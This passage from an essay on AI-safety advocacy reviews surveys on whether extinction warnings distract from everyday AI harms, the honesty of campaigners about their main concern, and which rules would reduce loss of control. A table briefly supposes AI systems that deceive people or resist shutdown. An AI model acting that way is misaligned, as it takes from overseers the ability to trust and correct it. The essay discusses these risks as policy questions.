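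In a small experiment within the survey, about half of the participants read one sentence on each risk, and the others read a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer descriptions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that more detail doesn't meaningfully increase concern, but with only about 200 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Everyone read at least a short description, so the experiment can't show how reading a description affects concern compared with reading nothing.

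### Do warnings of extinction distract from everyday harms?

Some critics say talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tested this in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi showed some people five headlines about existential risk, each with a short introduction, and showed a control group no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the different sets would read alike.

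The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation.

| Rating of immediate risks | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
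| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42, the only sign that extinction warnings distract people from everyday harms, came close, but it didn't appear in the larger third study. So the warnings probably don't make people care less about everyday harms, and may make them slightly more worried about them.

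Hoes and Gilardi also found that existential and immediate risks formed two separate factors, whereas Clearer Thinking found one dominant factor. Both findings can be true, because people who fear one kind of risk may tend to fear the other even though the two fears are distinct. Clearer Thinking's list also included few worries about AI taking control, so a separate factor for them would have been hard to find.

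A campaigner who starts with everyday harms needs to know whether concern spreads the other way, from jobs or bias to extinction. Hoes and Gilardi showed a third group headlines about immediate risks, so their data could help answer this, but their paper gives no estimate. A reader makes the same point in a comment on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that fear of one AI risk usually adds to fear of others.

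Campaigns may compete for money and politicians' time even if the public can worry about several things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not settle how institutions set their agendas and spend their funds. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, used to believe the distraction argument but has changed his mind. He says that safety groups and ethics groups have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 order on AI, despite their reluctance to cooperate.

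### Does a speaker have to mention their main fear?

A speaker who fears that AI will cause extinction can honestly talk about jobs at a union meeting, as long as they believe what they say about jobs. They would be dishonest if they denied their main concern when asked, or exaggerated a smaller concern because it's popular. Telling conservatives that a law will help America win the AI race, and telling liberals that the same law will slow the race, would also mislead at least one audience.

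No published experiment appears to have measured how much trust people lose in a campaigner whose main concern turns out to differ from the one presented. But the risk is clear, since safety advocates already face suspicion about their motives, partly because some of them helped to found or fund AI companies. The researcher Richard Ngo has said that outsiders find it "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations", according to Transformer. Opponents such as Marc Andreessen dismiss warnings about AI as "propaganda", and the discovery of a hidden motive would help them make that case.

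Talking about too many subjects could also make a warning less believable. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* imagines someone who warns that an asteroid will hit the Earth but still spends time discussing zoning, so listeners might reasonably doubt the warning. The essay criticises safety advocates who comment on housing, campus culture and unrelated foreign policy. Its argument is less convincing against someone who talks about AI's effects on jobs or children, because those problems come from the same technology and some of the same rules could help with them.

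Sherman says openly that extinction is his main concern, which is one way to avoid hiding anything. A speaker could do the same in a sentence, such as "I worry most about losing control of AI, but lost jobs are reason enough to act now."

### Winning the wrong rules

A campaign about everyday harms can succeed without changing the risk of catastrophe. The table shows how much some possible results of such campaigns would help prevent loss of control.

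| Rule | Would it help to prevent loss of control? |
|---|---|
| Age limits on chatbots | No |
| Retraining for people who lose their jobs | No |
| A local ban on data centres | Very little, if companies build them elsewhere |
| Safety tests before release | Yes, if they check whether the AI deceives people or resists shutdown |
| Independent audits | Yes, if auditors can examine systems that companies use only internally |
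| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, if it covers warnings about future dangers |

The details in the last three rows may decide whether a rule works, and a public campaign about children is unlikely to settle them. Safety advocates would have to work on the wording of the law while other people push to pass it. They would also have to keep campaigning afterwards, because politicians may think an age limit has solved the problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* adds that AI companies could dismiss a campaign about everyday harms as a moral panic.

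Campaigning only about extinction has a similar risk. McCoy argues that Congress will pass laws on AI in any case, and that the groups that take part will shape them. If safety advocates refuse to join a wider movement, others may write the rules without considering loss of control.

### Losing one party

An alliance can win supporters on one side of politics and lose them on the other. In February 2026, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote a book together about extinction from AI, met Senator Bernie Sanders, a prominent critic of billionaires. The meeting may have brought them attention on the left, but a Republican who dislikes Sanders might decide the cause isn't for them. Mowshowitz thinks something similar has already happened to the word "safety". He says the Trump administration came to associate it with left-wing concerns about AI ethics, and that this makes it harder to get people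 to listen to warnings about extinction.

A conservative group could make the case to conservatives and a separate progressive group to progressives, so that no speaker has to change arguments between audiences. But each group would probably want to attack the other party, and many bills need votes from both parties. The groups could agree on a short list of safeguards, even if they argued for them differently.

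### Agreement without action

Persuading people is of limited use if they do nothing afterwards. Only about one in fifteen of the people who told Battiston and colleagues that they would sign a petition did. Sherman thinks the main task is "persuading people that they can make a difference", more than persuading them that superintelligence is bad.

A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, which called for a halt to the AI race, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. McCoy expects protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres to draw far larger crowds. The turnout at data centre meetings supports him, but a data centre is also a local project that a council can reject within months. People may turn up because they have a good chance of winning rather than because they find the danger more frightening. In that case, warnings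 of extinction might also lead to more action if they came with a request people thought could succeed, such as asking their senator to vote for a particular bill.

Frightening messages could also encourage violence. In April 2026, police arrested a man on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. He had reportedly written about existential risk from AI. One case can't show that such warnings cause violence. PauseAI, a campaign group whose online forum he had used, condemned the attack. Transformer argues that an organised movement makes violence less likely because it gives angry people something lawful to do.
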